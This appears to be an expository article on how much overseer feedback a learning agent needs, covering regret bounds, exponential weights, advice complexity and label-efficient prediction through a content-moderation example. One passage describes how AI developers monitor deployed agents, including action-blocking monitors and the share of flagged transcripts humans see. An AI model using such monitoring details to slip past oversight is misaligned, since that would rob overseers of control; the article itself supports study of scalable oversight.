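# How much feedback an overseer must supply for a learning agent to stay competitive

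## The overseer, the agent and the benchmark

An overseer is a person or system that knows better than a learning agent what the agent should do, but has time to comment on only a few of its decisions. Researchers in online learning, the branch of machine-learning theory that studies agents that learn while making a long series of decisions, study how few comments an agent needs to do nearly as well as a fully informed one. AI safety researchers study this too, because AI systems now take far more actions than people can check. The answer depends heavily on the standard of comparison, whether the agent can recover from its mistakes, and whether the overseer is right.

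### Rounds, losses and reviews

The basic model runs for T rounds. In each round the agent sees a situation, picks an action and incurs a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the action was. The overseer can give feedback on k of the rounds, where k, the feedback budget, is usually much smaller than T. Feedback that arrives before the agent acts (advance advice) can improve both that decision and later ones, while feedback that arrives afterward (hindsight feedback) can improve only later ones.

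In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) motivate their version of the model with content moderation. Posts reach a platform one at a time, and the platform must decide whether to flag each one as harmful. Human reviewers can rule on at most k posts, and a software agent decides the rest. Suppose there are 1,000,000 posts, reviewers can review 10,000 of them, and a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. If the reviewers only corrected verdicts on the posts they read, they could prevent at most 10,000 errors. Any further gain has to come from what the agent learns from those posts about the other 990,000.

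The losses may follow any pattern, including the worst possible one for the agent, provided that the pattern is fixed before the first round and does not react to the agent's random choices. Such a source of losses is called an "oblivious adversary". A guarantee of this kind covers spammers who change their tactics every week, but not necessarily those who study the platform's verdicts and adapt.

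The model also rules out catastrophes, meaning mistakes that no later good conduct can make up for, because no round can add more than 1 to the agent's loss and a verdict on one post does not affect which posts arrive next. Russo and colleagues further assume that the overseer names the best action whenever it is asked, which human moderators do not always do.

Russo and colleagues let the agent choose among n fixed actions and leave the situation out of the formal model. Taken literally, that gives the platform two actions, flag and leave up, and the only constant policies are flagging everything and flagging nothing. The usual solution is to treat the n actions as rules. Each rule takes a post and returns a verdict, and the agent chooses which rule to follow. "Flag any post with a known scam link" is a rule, and so is a trained classifier at a particular setting. The collection of rules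 is the policy class. A single correct human ruling on a post reveals the loss of every rule in the class, because there are only two verdicts and each rule's verdict either matches the ruling or doesn't.

### Regret and the competitive ratio

Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of whatever benchmark one has chosen. With the best fixed option as the benchmark, the definition is

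R(T) = Σₜ E[ℓₜ(iₜ)] − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)

where iₜ is the agent's choice in round t, ℓₜ(i) is the loss of option i in that round, and E averages over any coin flips the agent uses. Say that ten posts arrive, the agent misjudges four of them, and the best rule misjudges three. The regret is 1, or 0.1 per post. If the agent had misjudged only two, the regret would be −1, which is perfectly possible, because an agent may switch between rules and the benchmark may not.

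The usual aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so regret per round goes to zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of T, it is 100 over 10,000 posts, or one extra error per hundred posts, and 1,000 over 1,000,000 posts, or one per thousand.

Unlike regret, which is a difference, the competitive ratio is a quotient. It is the highest value, over all possible inputs, of the agent's cost divided by the lowest cost achievable with the whole future known. Suppose a new language appears in the platform's posts, and the platform needs a translation tool for an unknown number of days. The tool costs 1 a day to rent or 10 to buy. A sensible policy is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the need ends within nine days, the platform has paid the least possible. If it lasts ten days or more, the platform pays 9 + 10 = 19, when buying on the first day would have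 cost 10. The worst case is 19/10, so the policy's competitive ratio is 1.9.

An agent can do well by one measure and badly by the other. If it makes 51,000 errors where the best decisions would produce 50,000, its regret is 1,000 and its ratio is 1.02. With 1,010 errors against 10, the regret is still 1,000 but the ratio is 101. If the best decisions would produce no errors, as in moderation, where every post has a right verdict, a single error by the agent makes the ratio infinite. Ratios suit problems in which even someone who knew the future would incur some loss, such as choosing whether to rent or buy.

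### Four benchmarks

"Nearly as well as a fully informed agent" has at least four readings, which can differ greatly. The five posts in the table are enough to show this. Their correct verdicts alternate between flag and leave up.

| Post | Right verdict | Flag everything | Leave everything up | Human reviewer | Agent that copies the leading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | right | wrong | right | wrong |
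| 2 | leave up | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | flag | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | leave up | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | flag | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Errors | | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

**The best single rule in hindsight** is the rule in the class that would have had the smallest total loss if applied to every post. If the class contains only "flag everything" and "leave everything up", the best single rule makes two errors.

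**The offline optimum** is the best sequence of decisions for someone who sees the whole input in advance. It makes no errors on the alternating posts. If the pattern continues to 1,000,000 posts, the best single rule makes 500,000 errors, so an agent that is wrong half the time has zero regret against that rule and a regret of 500,000 against the offline optimum. A richer policy class narrows the gap (here the rule "flag every odd-numbered post" would close it), but the designer has to think of the right rule beforehand.

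The choice between these benchmarks can by itself determine how much feedback the agent needs. Suppose the right verdicts are fair coin flips, unrelated to anything in the posts. Learning doesn't help, and an agent without advice makes about 500,000 errors. The best single rule makes the same number, give or take a few hundred, so the agent can match it with no reviews. To approach the offline optimum, the agent needs advance advice on nearly every post. With 10,000 such reviews, it still makes about 495,000 errors. A guarantee against the offline optimum that holds for every possible input must hold for this one too, even though real posts are more predictable than coin flips.

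**The mentor** is an overseer who, when asked, shows the action they would take in the present situation. The mentor does not know the future, and their mistakes count as part of the standard. The reviewer in the table slips on the fourth post, so an agent that reproduced the reviewer's verdicts exactly would have zero regret against the mentor but would still make one error. On these five posts the mentor is a tougher standard than the best single rule, though a careless mentor would be an easier one. Measuring an agent against a mentor is attractive when nobody can write down the loss but somebody competent can do the job.

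**An agent trained with feedback on every round** uses the same learning method as the agent under test, but with the budget set to k = T. For the platform, that means running the same software with human rulings on all 1,000,000 posts. Of the four benchmarks, this one best isolates the effect of the missing feedback, and an engineer can measure that effect by training the system twice. But the benchmark shares every fault of the learning method, so matching it is no achievement if the method is poor. The last column of the table shows an agent that learns the right verdict after every post and always copies whichever rule has made fewer errors so far, with ties going to "leave everything up". It is wrong on all five posts. On the first post the rules are tied, so it wrongly leaves the post up. That puts "flag everything" ahead, so it wrongly flags the second post. The rules are then tied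 again, and the pattern repeats.

### Exponential weights

The standard remedy for this kind of failure is to choose a rule at random, favouring those that have done well, instead of always copying the leader. The best-known method, exponential weights or Hedge, starts every rule with a weight of 1. In each round the agent follows a rule drawn with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each rule's weight by exp(−η × that rule's loss), where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. This slightly lowers the weight of every rule that was wrong and leaves the others unchanged. On the five posts above, with two rules and η at about 0.37, Hedge makes 2.7 errors on average, against five for the agent that copies the leader. On 1,000,000 alternating posts, with η reduced to suit the longer run, Hedge makes roughly 100 more errors than the best single rule, while the copying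 agent makes 500,000 more than that rule.

The proof that Hedge works on any sequence is short, and Russo and colleagues build their own algorithms on it. Follow the sum of all the weights. It starts at n, the number of rules. Each time the agent expects to lose something, the sum shrinks, by a factor of roughly 1 − η × the agent's expected loss in that round. But the sum can never fall below the weight of any one rule i, which by the end is exp(−η × L(i)), with L(i) the total loss of that rule. If the agent lost a great deal while some rule lost little, these two facts would contradict each other. Worked out, they give

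agent's expected loss ≤ (L(i) + (log n)/η) / (1 − η)

for every rule i, the best one included. A large η makes the agent overreact, which costs about η × L(i), at most ηT. A small η makes it slow to learn, which costs (log n)/η. Setting η to the square root of (log n)/T balances the two, and the regret is then of the order of the square root of T log n. For the platform the square root of T is 1,000, so Hedge makes about 1,000 more errors than the best single rule, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The logarithm is kind to large policy classes: going from two rules to a million multiplies the bound by less than five.

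Without some extra form of help, no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. For example, if fair coin flips decide the right verdicts, every agent makes 500,000 errors on average. The luckier of the two rules "flag everything" and "leave everything up" makes about 400 fewer on average. That gap grows with the square root of T, and no agent can know in advance which rule will be luckier.

These results all compare the agent with the best single rule. They assume bounded losses that do not carry over from round to round, correct feedback, and full feedback, meaning that the agent learns the loss of every rule in every round. For the platform, Hedge with full feedback needs 1,000,000 human reviews.

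### Why feedback is scarce

If one review takes a minute, 10,000 reviews take about a month of full-time work, and a million take a little over eight years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described the general constraint in terms of cost. He was discussing reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the agent's actions and training pushes the agent towards actions that score well. Suppose the overseer supplies the scores, and one judgement costs ten times as much as one action by the policy, the trained system that picks the actions. Then the overseer can judge fewer than one action in ten, because at one in ten, oversight costs as much as running the agent and doubles the total cost. Judging one action in a hundred would add a tenth to the cost of running the agent, and judging every action would make the total eleven times the cost of the agent alone.

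The arithmetic reflects a worry about competition. Other developers can train against automatic scores that take little effort to produce, so a safer method that needs many times the resources may go unused. Christiano allows that even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning altogether. The condition only limits how much feedback an overseer can give while the agent stays competitive, and whether an agent can learn well from so little is a separate question. Christiano's candidate is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets real scores on some rounds and has to manage without them on the rest. An agent that finds good actions by scoring many candidates will then have to score fewer of them, or score them with a rough imitation of the overseer. How much worse it would perform is hard to say without experiments.

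The ratio of ten suits an overseer that is itself a program, but human overseers are more expensive. If a human judgement costs a thousand times as much as the agent's action, the same condition leaves the platform with fewer than 1,000 reviews. Some work is also too hard for the overseer to judge at any price, a problem that proposals for scalable oversight are meant to solve.

At any one time in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure comes from measurements that Anthropic published in September. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A second automated system reviews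 what the agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Humans see about 50 of these, the ones the system ranks highest, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports. The agents also get human feedback from the people who set their tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often people did this kind of steering. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate each task's length and whether the agent had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

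This figure measures the help given, which could be quite different from the least help needed. A researcher may step in out of impatience when the agent would have succeeded alone, or step in three times when one well-chosen remark would have been enough. The figure also covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that failed for lack of a timely correction. To find the minimum, someone would have to run comparable tasks with different limits on the number of interventions and see where the success rate starts to drop.

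OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), comes a little closer by estimating how often agents finish a task on their own. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and for two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve the models. An overseer who divided a fixed number of interventions evenly between these two kinds of work would probably waste many of them on monitoring.

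## How many bits of advice about the future are needed

Computer scientists measure how much information a problem requires by imagining an ideal overseer, called an oracle, that knows the whole future and never lies. The problem's advice complexity is the length of the shortest message from the oracle that lets an agent make good decisions. Researchers nearly always judge those decisions against the offline optimum, the best result possible when the whole future is known in advance.

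### The advice tape

In the standard model, the oracle has unlimited computing power and sees all T rounds before the first one begins. It writes bits on a tape, and the agent reads as many of them as it likes, whenever it likes. The agent's advice complexity is the largest number of bits it reads on any input of length at most T. The researcher fixes a competitive ratio and looks for the smallest number of bits that achieves it. The bits can encode anything, such as the verdicts on the next fifty posts, the number of harmful posts still to come, or the position of the best rule in a list that the agent already has.

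An agent that reads b bits of advice amounts to 2^b agents without advice, from which the oracle picks the best one for the input. This is because there are 2^b possible messages, and each one fixes how the agent acts. Ten bits, for example, give the oracle a choice of 1,024 agents. Many proofs in this field start from this observation.

In the earliest version of the model, the agent put questions to the oracle, and the answers could have any length, including zero. Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Advice Complexity of a Class of Hard Online Problems* that silence then worked as an extra signal, because an answer of "at most one bit" had three options: 0, 1 or nothing. A second version prevented this by having the oracle send a fixed number of bits for every request. But that version uses at least one bit per round, or T in total, which for many problems is already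 enough for perfect decisions. The tape allows totals that grow more slowly than T. It is infinitely long, so the agent can't learn anything from its length. To send a number, the oracle must also mark where the number ends, which roughly doubles the bits needed. Telling the agent that there will be 1,000,000 posts takes 41 bits.

### Guessing verdicts

Many lower bounds in this field rest on a game called string guessing. In each round the agent guesses a bit and then learns the right one, and nothing in the earlier rounds gives a clue to the later ones. This is the moderation platform with fair coin flips for verdicts. Getting every verdict right takes T bits. Getting a fraction α of them right, where α is more than a half, takes about

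(1 − H(α)) × T bits, with H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

H is the binary entropy, which measures how unpredictable a coin is if it lands heads with probability α. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. For α = 0.9 it is 0.469, so 90% accuracy on 1,000 posts takes (1 − 0.469) × 1,000 = 531 bits.

The figure of 531 comes from counting the 2^1000 possible sequences of verdicts. Suppose an agent reads a message and then makes at most 100 errors on a sequence. Anyone who knows the message and the rounds in which the agent erred can reconstruct the sequence, because each right verdict is either the agent's guess or the opposite. So the number of sequences on which a given message keeps the agent to 100 errors is no more than the number of ways to place up to 100 errors among 1,000 rounds, which is at most 2^469. Covering all 2^1000 sequences therefore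 takes at least 2^531 messages, and telling that many messages apart takes 531 bits.

The oracle can come very close to this minimum. It and the agent agree beforehand on a list of slightly more than 2^531 sequences, chosen so that every possible sequence differs from some entry in at most 100 places. The oracle then gives the agent the number of an entry that is this close to the correct sequence, and the agent follows that entry. Mikkelsen (2015), in *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future*, credits the matching bounds to Böckenhauer and colleagues and shows that the lower bound also holds for agents that make random choices.

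A reviewer who rules on individual posts conveys information much less efficiently. For the agent to reach 90% accuracy, the reviewer has to rule on 800 of the 1,000 posts, because the agent guesses only about half of the other 200 correctly.

| Share of 1,000 verdicts right | Rulings on single posts | Bits from an all-seeing oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 29 |
| 75% | 500 | 189 |
| 90% | 800 | 531 |
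| 99% | 980 | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A simple code achieves part of the saving by dividing the posts into groups of three and using one bit to give the majority verdict in each group. The agent applies that verdict to all three posts and is right 75% of the time on average, using 333 bits instead of 500 rulings. The advantage of bits over rulings is greatest when there are few of either. With 10,000 rulings on 1,000,000 coin-flip posts, the agent makes about 495,000 errors, as calculated in the previous section. With 10,000 bits from an oracle that has seen all the verdicts, it makes about 441,000.

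The agent needs more bits of advice when each decision has more options. If it has to pick the one right action out of four, the general form of the bound gives about 1,370 bits for 90% accuracy over 1,000 rounds.

### Naming the best rule

If the benchmark is the best single rule in hindsight, the agent needs very little advice. Suppose it has a list of 100 rules. The oracle checks which one will make the fewest errors and writes its number on the tape. That takes seven bits, which can distinguish 128 items. In general, naming the best of n rules takes log₂ n bits, rounded up, regardless of the number of posts. A class of a million rules needs 20 bits.

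With those seven bits, the agent has zero regret against the best rule, whatever the posts look like. But if the verdicts are coin flips, the best of 100 unrelated rules makes only about 1,250 fewer errors than the 500,000 expected from guessing. The agent would still make about 499,000 errors, and avoiding all of them would take a million bits.

The choice of benchmark matters just as much without an oracle. In *Online MinCut*, Banerjee and Ding (2020) study an agent that splits a network in two in every round, trying to cut links with the smallest possible total weight. The weights change from round to round, and the agent learns them only after it has chosen. With no advice, the agent can achieve sublinear regret against the best single split, but its regret against the best split for each round can grow in proportion to T. Regret against this second benchmark stays sublinear only if the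 total change in the weights over the whole run is limited. If that total is at most V, regret of order V is achievable, and Banerjee and Ding prove that no agent can improve on that order.

### When one miss ruins everything

In string guessing, every error carries the same penalty. Suppose instead that leaving up a single harmful post is a catastrophe, while flagging any post, harmful or not, carries a penalty of 1. The agent must flag every harmful post and as few others as possible. Boyar and colleagues call this asymmetric string guessing. Without advice, the agent can't safely leave any post up, because that post might be harmful. If it flags all 1,000,000 posts, perhaps only one needed flagging, and its total penalty may therefore be a million times the minimum.

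A simple scheme achieves any whole-number ratio c. It divides the posts into groups of c and uses one bit per group to indicate whether the group contains a harmful post. The agent flags every post in the marked groups, so it flags at most c − 1 harmless posts for each harmful one. The scheme uses T/c bits, which is 500,000 bits for a ratio of 2 on a million posts.

Boyar and colleagues improve on this with covering designs, which mathematicians had studied for other reasons. Say that t posts are harmful. The agent and the oracle each compute the same list of sets, where every set contains ct posts and any t posts one might pick all lie together in at least one set. The oracle writes the number of a set that contains all the harmful posts, and the agent flags that set. The shortest such list has roughly as many entries as the number of ways to choose t posts out of T, divided by the number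 of ways to choose t out of ct. For the worst value of t, the number of bits comes to

log₂(1 + (c − 1)^(c−1) / c^c) × T

give or take a term of order log T, and no agent can manage with fewer. For c = 2 the fraction is 1/4, and log₂ 1.25 is about 0.32, so a million posts need 322,000 bits. A ratio of 10 needs about 55,000. The result always lies between 0.53 T/c and T/c, so tolerating ten times as many flags cuts the advice by a factor of very roughly ten. Any constant ratio still needs advice in proportion to T, whereas in ordinary string guessing one bit (the more common verdict) is enough to get half the answers right.

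These figures assume the number of harmful posts that requires the most bits of advice, which for c = 2 is one post in five. If only 10,000 of the million posts are harmful, the same calculation gives about 61,000 bits.

The game is artificial, but Boyar and colleagues show that several standard problems are exactly as hard. One example is accepting as many requests as possible when some of them clash. The agent may accept a request that clashes with every later one, even though the later ones don't clash with each other. It then ends up with one request where the offline optimum has nearly all of them. For this whole class of problems, the best method uses only the advice, because in the worst case the order of the requests makes them useless as evidence.

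*Weighted Online Problems with Advice* (Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent can need more advice when requests have different weights, so that some flags carry a far larger penalty than others. With fewer than T bits, an agent in the weighted guessing game cannot guarantee any ratio, because one needless flag may add more than the best solution's total penalty. The weights add little to the advice needed when the agent is maximizing the value of what it accepts, or when it is minimizing the total penalty and the largest weight is not vastly greater than the smallest.

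### Paging and online search

Paging is the problem of managing a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose the cache holds 100 pages of data. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, the agent has to load it and throw another page out. The agent tries to load as few pages as possible, and the best page to throw out depends on which pages the program will request next.

One bit of advice per request is enough for the agent to match the offline optimum. The bit records whether the optimal solution keeps the requested page in memory until its next request. The agent throws out only pages marked "no", so it never loads a page that the optimal solution would already have in memory.

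Much less advice helps surprisingly little. Without advice or randomness, no agent can guarantee a ratio below 100, the size of the cache. Mikkelsen reports that seven bits in total lower this to about 20 plus a constant. But an agent that flips coins achieves a ratio of the same order without any advice, and its best possible ratio is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Mikkelsen proves that no sublinear amount of advice can beat 5.2 either. Before his paper, the best known lower bound for sublinear advice was a ratio of 1.25, so it was still possible that a short message could nearly solve the problem.

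A number of bits proportional to T can still be a small fraction of T. For a cache of 100 pages and a ratio of 2, Mikkelsen's explicit bound is about 3,600 bits per million requests. The scheme above uses a million bits for the same number of requests, though it achieves a ratio of 1.

Online search needs far less advice. A trader has one asset to sell and sees one price a day for T days. Each day the trader can sell at that price or wait, but an asset still unsold on the last day must go at that day's price. *Advice Complexity of the Online Search Problem* (Clemente, Hromkovič and colleagues, 2016) shows that achieving the offline optimum takes log₂ T bits, just enough to identify the best day. For 1,000 days that is ten bits, or about twice as many if the trader doesn't know how long the market will stay open.

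The trader needs at least this much advice. Prices could rise a little every day and then, on some day, crash to the minimum for good. Markets that follow this pattern look the same until the crash, but each has a different best day to sell. With fewer than T possible messages, the trader gets the same message in two of these markets and sells on the wrong day in at least one of them.

Shorter messages also help a great deal here. Suppose all prices lie between 1 and 100. Without advice, the best deterministic policy is to accept the first price of at least 10, which guarantees a ratio of 10. One bit lets the oracle choose between two thresholds, 4.64 and 21.5. If the highest price will reach 21.5, the trader uses the higher threshold and gets at least 21.5 when the best was at most 100. If the peak will fall between the two, the lower threshold secures at least 4.64 when the best was below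 21.5. If prices will never reach 4.64, the trader still gets at least 1. In all three cases the ratio is at most 4.64. In general, b bits give

(highest price / lowest price)^(1/(2^b + 1))

which Clemente and colleagues prove is the best possible for any b below log₂ T. Two bits bring the ratio to 2.5 and four bits to 1.3. No agent that relies on coin flips alone can get below about 3.3 in this example, so two bits of advice are worth more than any amount of randomness.

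The two problems differ in how many facts about the future matter. The trader sees a thousand prices but makes one sale, so the only fact needed is the right day to sell. Managing the cache requires a new fact for almost every page that has to be loaded.

### Sublinear advice and coin flips

Mikkelsen turned this difference into a general theorem. In the earlier choice between renting a translation tool for 1 a day and buying it for 10, the agent needs only one bit, which tells it whether the need will last at least ten days. If new languages keep appearing, each with its own tool and its own unknown duration, the oracle has to supply a bit for each language. A message that covers only a vanishing share of them barely changes the agent's average cost.

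Mikkelsen calls a problem repeatable if hard inputs can follow one another in this way and their costs add up. For such problems, he proves that an agent with a sublinear amount of advice cannot achieve a better competitive ratio than the known lower bound for randomized agents without advice. (The lower bound has to come from random inputs of limited length, as most do.) Paging is repeatable, and so is the problem of a computer deciding in each idle period whether to stay on or go to sleep, which is a repeated rent-or-buy choice. For the sleep problem, neither randomization nor sublinear advice can bring the ratio below about 1.58.

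To prove the theorem, start with a random input that is hard for every agent without advice, costing it at least t on average. String together r independent copies. A message of b bits can carry only b/r bits per copy on average, however cleverly the oracle encodes it. With so little information, the agent's picture of each copy is almost the same as it would have been without the message. Mikkelsen makes this precise by showing that the agent's expected total cost is at least

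r × (t − 2C√(b/r))

where C is the most that any agent can lose on one copy. With one bit of advice per 10,000 copies, for example, the average cost of a copy falls by at most 0.02C. If b grows more slowly than r, the saving per copy goes to zero.

The exponential weights method, Hedge, leads to the same conclusion from the opposite direction. An agent with b bits of advice is equivalent to the best of 2^b agents without advice, and Hedge can use these agents as its rules. Because the logarithm of their number is proportional to b, Hedge's regret is of order √(Tb), which is negligible per round when b is sublinear in T. On the platform, with b = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, the sharpest standard form of the guarantee allows Hedge at most about 59,000 more errors than the best of the 2^10,000 agents makes. When the verdicts are coin flips, 10,000 bits of advice also prevent about 59,000 errors.

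Blum and Burch had used this idea to replace a constant number of advice bits, and Mikkelsen extended it to any sublinear number. The idea works only if the agent can switch from one rule's position to another's with limited loss, which excludes catastrophes. Nobody could run 2^10,000 rules, so this is a result about information, not a practical method. Hedge also needs full feedback. In paging, the agent can work out every rule's loss from the requests, but on the platform that takes human rulings. An agent that does without advice about the future may therefore still need a lot of feedback about the past.

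Some problems, such as bin packing, are not repeatable. In bin packing, the agent puts items of different sizes into as few containers as possible, and an item may later share a container with items from any part of the sequence. A constant number of advice bits is enough to beat every randomized agent, but not to reach the optimum. *Online Bin Packing with Advice* (2012) shows, by a reduction from string guessing, that ratios close enough to 1 require linear advice, and Mikkelsen later proved that this holds for any ratio below about 1.17.

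### What carries over to a real overseer

The lower bounds apply to every possible informant, because no forecaster, human expert or other AI system can give more useful advice in b bits than an oracle that knows everything. Clemente and colleagues point out that this settles many questions at once. For example, if advice of order log T bits does not improve performance on a problem, then telling the agent how many rounds there will be, or how many requests of a certain kind to expect, cannot help.

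To apply the bounds to human feedback, we have to convert reviews into bits. If the agent chooses which posts to ask about, as in the model of Russo and colleagues, each ruling of "flag" or "leave up" carries at most one bit, so 10,000 reviews carry at most 10,000 bits. If the overseer chooses when to speak, silence also carries information, as it did in the earliest advice model. The timing of 10,000 interventions among 1,000,000 posts can convey about 81,000 bits, because there are so many ways to place them. An overseer could therefore correct a classifier that is wrong on exactly 1% of posts by stepping in only on those 10,000, but would have to read all million posts to know when to step in.

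The lower bounds are also for the worst possible input. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy on any input of a million posts takes at least 531,000 bits of advice, but a decent classifier may need none on most ordinary posts.

The upper bounds are much harder to transfer because they assume an oracle that is always right and has usually seen the future. A moderator may know the right verdict on the current post but not on posts that nobody has written yet, and so cannot use the code that achieves 90% with 531 bits. If the verdicts are coin flips, that moderator still needs 800 rulings to reach 90%. Even naming the best of 100 rules with seven bits requires knowing how each rule will perform on the whole stream. An overseer without that knowledge has to judge the rules by their record on posts that somebody has already reviewed.

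## Learning from outcomes the overseer reveals on some rounds

A small sample of past posts can be enough to show which rules have a good record. The agent decides on every post immediately, and human reviewers later rule on a few of them. This hindsight feedback helps only by showing the agent which rules to trust from then on. Helmbold and Panizza introduced this problem in 1997 as label-efficient prediction, where a label is the right answer for one round. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (2005), Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz worked out, up to a constant factor, how the lowest achievable regret depends on the number of labels.

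### Reviewing posts at random

The agent runs a modified version of Hedge. After giving its verdict on a post, it sends the post to a reviewer with probability k/T. The reviewer's ruling reveals the loss of every rule, and the agent updates its weights. If the post isn't reviewed, the weights stay the same. With k = 10,000 reviews for T = 1,000,000 posts, the agent sends an average of one post in a hundred to a reviewer.

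The other change is that the agent divides each loss it observes by k/T. A rule that misjudges a reviewed post gets a loss of 100 instead of 1, to stand in for the roughly 99 posts that nobody reviewed. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It makes the estimate unbiased, meaning right on average. If a rule's true loss in some round is ℓ, the agent's estimate is ℓ × T/k with probability k/T and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is

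(k/T) × (ℓ × T/k) + (1 − k/T) × 0 = ℓ

This holds for every rule in every round, whatever pattern the losses follow.

The estimate for any single post is very poor. If the true loss is 1, the estimate is either 0 or 100. Its variance is ℓ² × (T/k − 1), or 99 for a loss of 1, and halving the number of reviews roughly doubles it. Over many posts, the errors largely cancel. If a rule misjudges 300,000 of the million posts, the agent's estimate of that total is typically off by about 5,500, or less than 2%.

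The coin has to be unpredictable. Suppose reviewers looked at every hundredth post instead, and those posts happened to be harmless while all the others were harmful. The agent would learn to leave everything up, and it would be wrong on 99% of posts.

### The regret bound

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove the bound by following the sum of the weights, as in the proof for ordinary Hedge. What changes is a correction term that depends on the squares of the losses, which are now estimates. No estimate exceeds T/k, so its square is at most T/k times the estimate itself. Adding up the rounds and taking averages, which turns the estimates back into true losses, gives

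R(T) ≤ (log n)/η + ηT²/(2k)

where n is the number of rules and log is the natural logarithm. With full feedback, k equals T and the last term is ηT/2. Scarce feedback multiplies that term by T/k, so the agent has to learn more slowly to keep the noise under control. The best learning rate is √(2k log n)/T, and the result is

R(T) ≤ T × √(2 log n / k)

Given 100 rules and 10,000 reviews for a million posts, the agent averages at most about 30,000 more errors than the best single rule, where the average is over the agent's coin flips. A rule loses only 3% of its weight for each error a reviewer finds.

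Like the guarantee for ordinary Hedge, this one holds only if the rulings are correct, and it does not cover catastrophes. It still holds against spammers who study the platform's verdicts and adapt, even if they know which earlier posts went to reviewers, as long as they cannot predict the next coin flip.

Dividing the bound by T gives an average regret per post of √(2 log n / k), which does not depend on T. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. With 100 rules, bringing the bound on average regret down to 0.05 takes about 3,700 reviews. That is under 0.4% of a million posts, and the number of reviews would be the same for a billion posts.

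| Average regret | Extra errors on a million posts | Reviews for 100 rules | Reviews for a million rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 921 | 2,763 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 3,684 | 11,052 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 23,026 | 69,078 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 92,103 | 276,310 |

Whether 3,700 reviews are enough depends on whether the platform cares about average or total regret. An average regret of 0.05 still allows 50,000 extra errors, while Hedge with full feedback makes at most about 1,500 in its sharpest standard form. To keep its total regret at the full-feedback level, an agent needs a number of reviews proportional to T. By the formula above, reviewing a quarter of the posts instead of all of them doubles the bound, and reviewing one in a hundred multiplies it by ten. A platform that grows tenfold needs ten times as many reviewers to keep the same standard.

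If the platform only wants its average regret to shrink towards zero eventually, almost any growing number of reviews is enough. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the average goes to zero with certainty, not just in expectation, if the number of reviews grows faster than log₂ T × log₂ log₂ T. That product is 86 for a million posts and 147 for a billion. But the result only concerns how fast the number of reviews grows, so 86 reviews would not guarantee anything useful on a million posts.

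Random reviewing may exceed the budget if the coin lands heads too often. To keep that risk below 0.25% with a budget of 10,000, the agent can aim for an average of about 9,650 reviews. The regret in a single run may also be well above its expected value. The bound that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove for 99% of runs depends on k in the same way but has much larger constants. It allows 238,000 extra errors, where the bound on expected regret allows 30,000.

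### Why no agent can do much better

The lower bound comes from a stream of posts on which the two rules "flag everything" and "leave everything up" are almost equally good. A hidden coin flip sets the probability that "flag" is the right verdict to slightly above or slightly below one half. With k reviews, this probability differs from one half by 1/(4√k), which is a quarter of a percentage point when k is 10,000.

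Suppose "flag" is right 50.25% of the time. A reviewer who rules on 10,000 posts will find about 5,025 harmful ones, but chance can easily move that count by 50 either way. The agent therefore favours the wrong rule with probability at least 28%, even after using its whole budget. Choosing the posts cleverly doesn't help because they are all alike. Each time the agent follows the worse rule, its chance of error is half a percentage point higher, so on a million posts it makes at least 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.28 = 1,400 extra errors on average. In general, the regret is at least 0.14 × T/√k. For larger classes of rules, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lower bound of 0.0384 × T × √(log₂ n / k).

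The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way, but their constants are far apart. With two rules and an average regret of 0.05, the upper bound is 555 reviews and the lower bound is 8. The figure of 3,700 reviews for 100 rules is also an upper bound, so the true minimum could be much smaller. The lower bound applies only when rulings arrive after the agent has acted. With enough reviews, Russo and colleagues get below it by having the overseer rule before the agent acts.

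### When fewer reviews suffice

Reviewing at random already works better if one of the rules is very good. If the best rule never errs, the regret is on the order of T × log(nT)/k. With 100 rules and a million posts, an average regret of 0.05 then requires about 370 reviews, ignoring constants.

An agent that chooses which posts to send can avoid many more reviews. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) begins with the case in which one rule is perfect. The agent discards every rule that a verdict contradicts and follows the majority of the rest. If the remaining rules all agree on a post, they must be right, so the agent doesn't ask for a review. If they split evenly, it always asks. If a quarter of them dissent, it asks half the time, and if one in 1,024 dissents, it asks a tenth of the time. With n rules, the agent makes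 at most log₂ n errors on average, which is 6.6 for 100 rules. An agent that follows the majority and sees every correct verdict has the same guarantee. With 100 rules, the selective agent never needs more than 99 reviews, because each one eliminates at least one rule.

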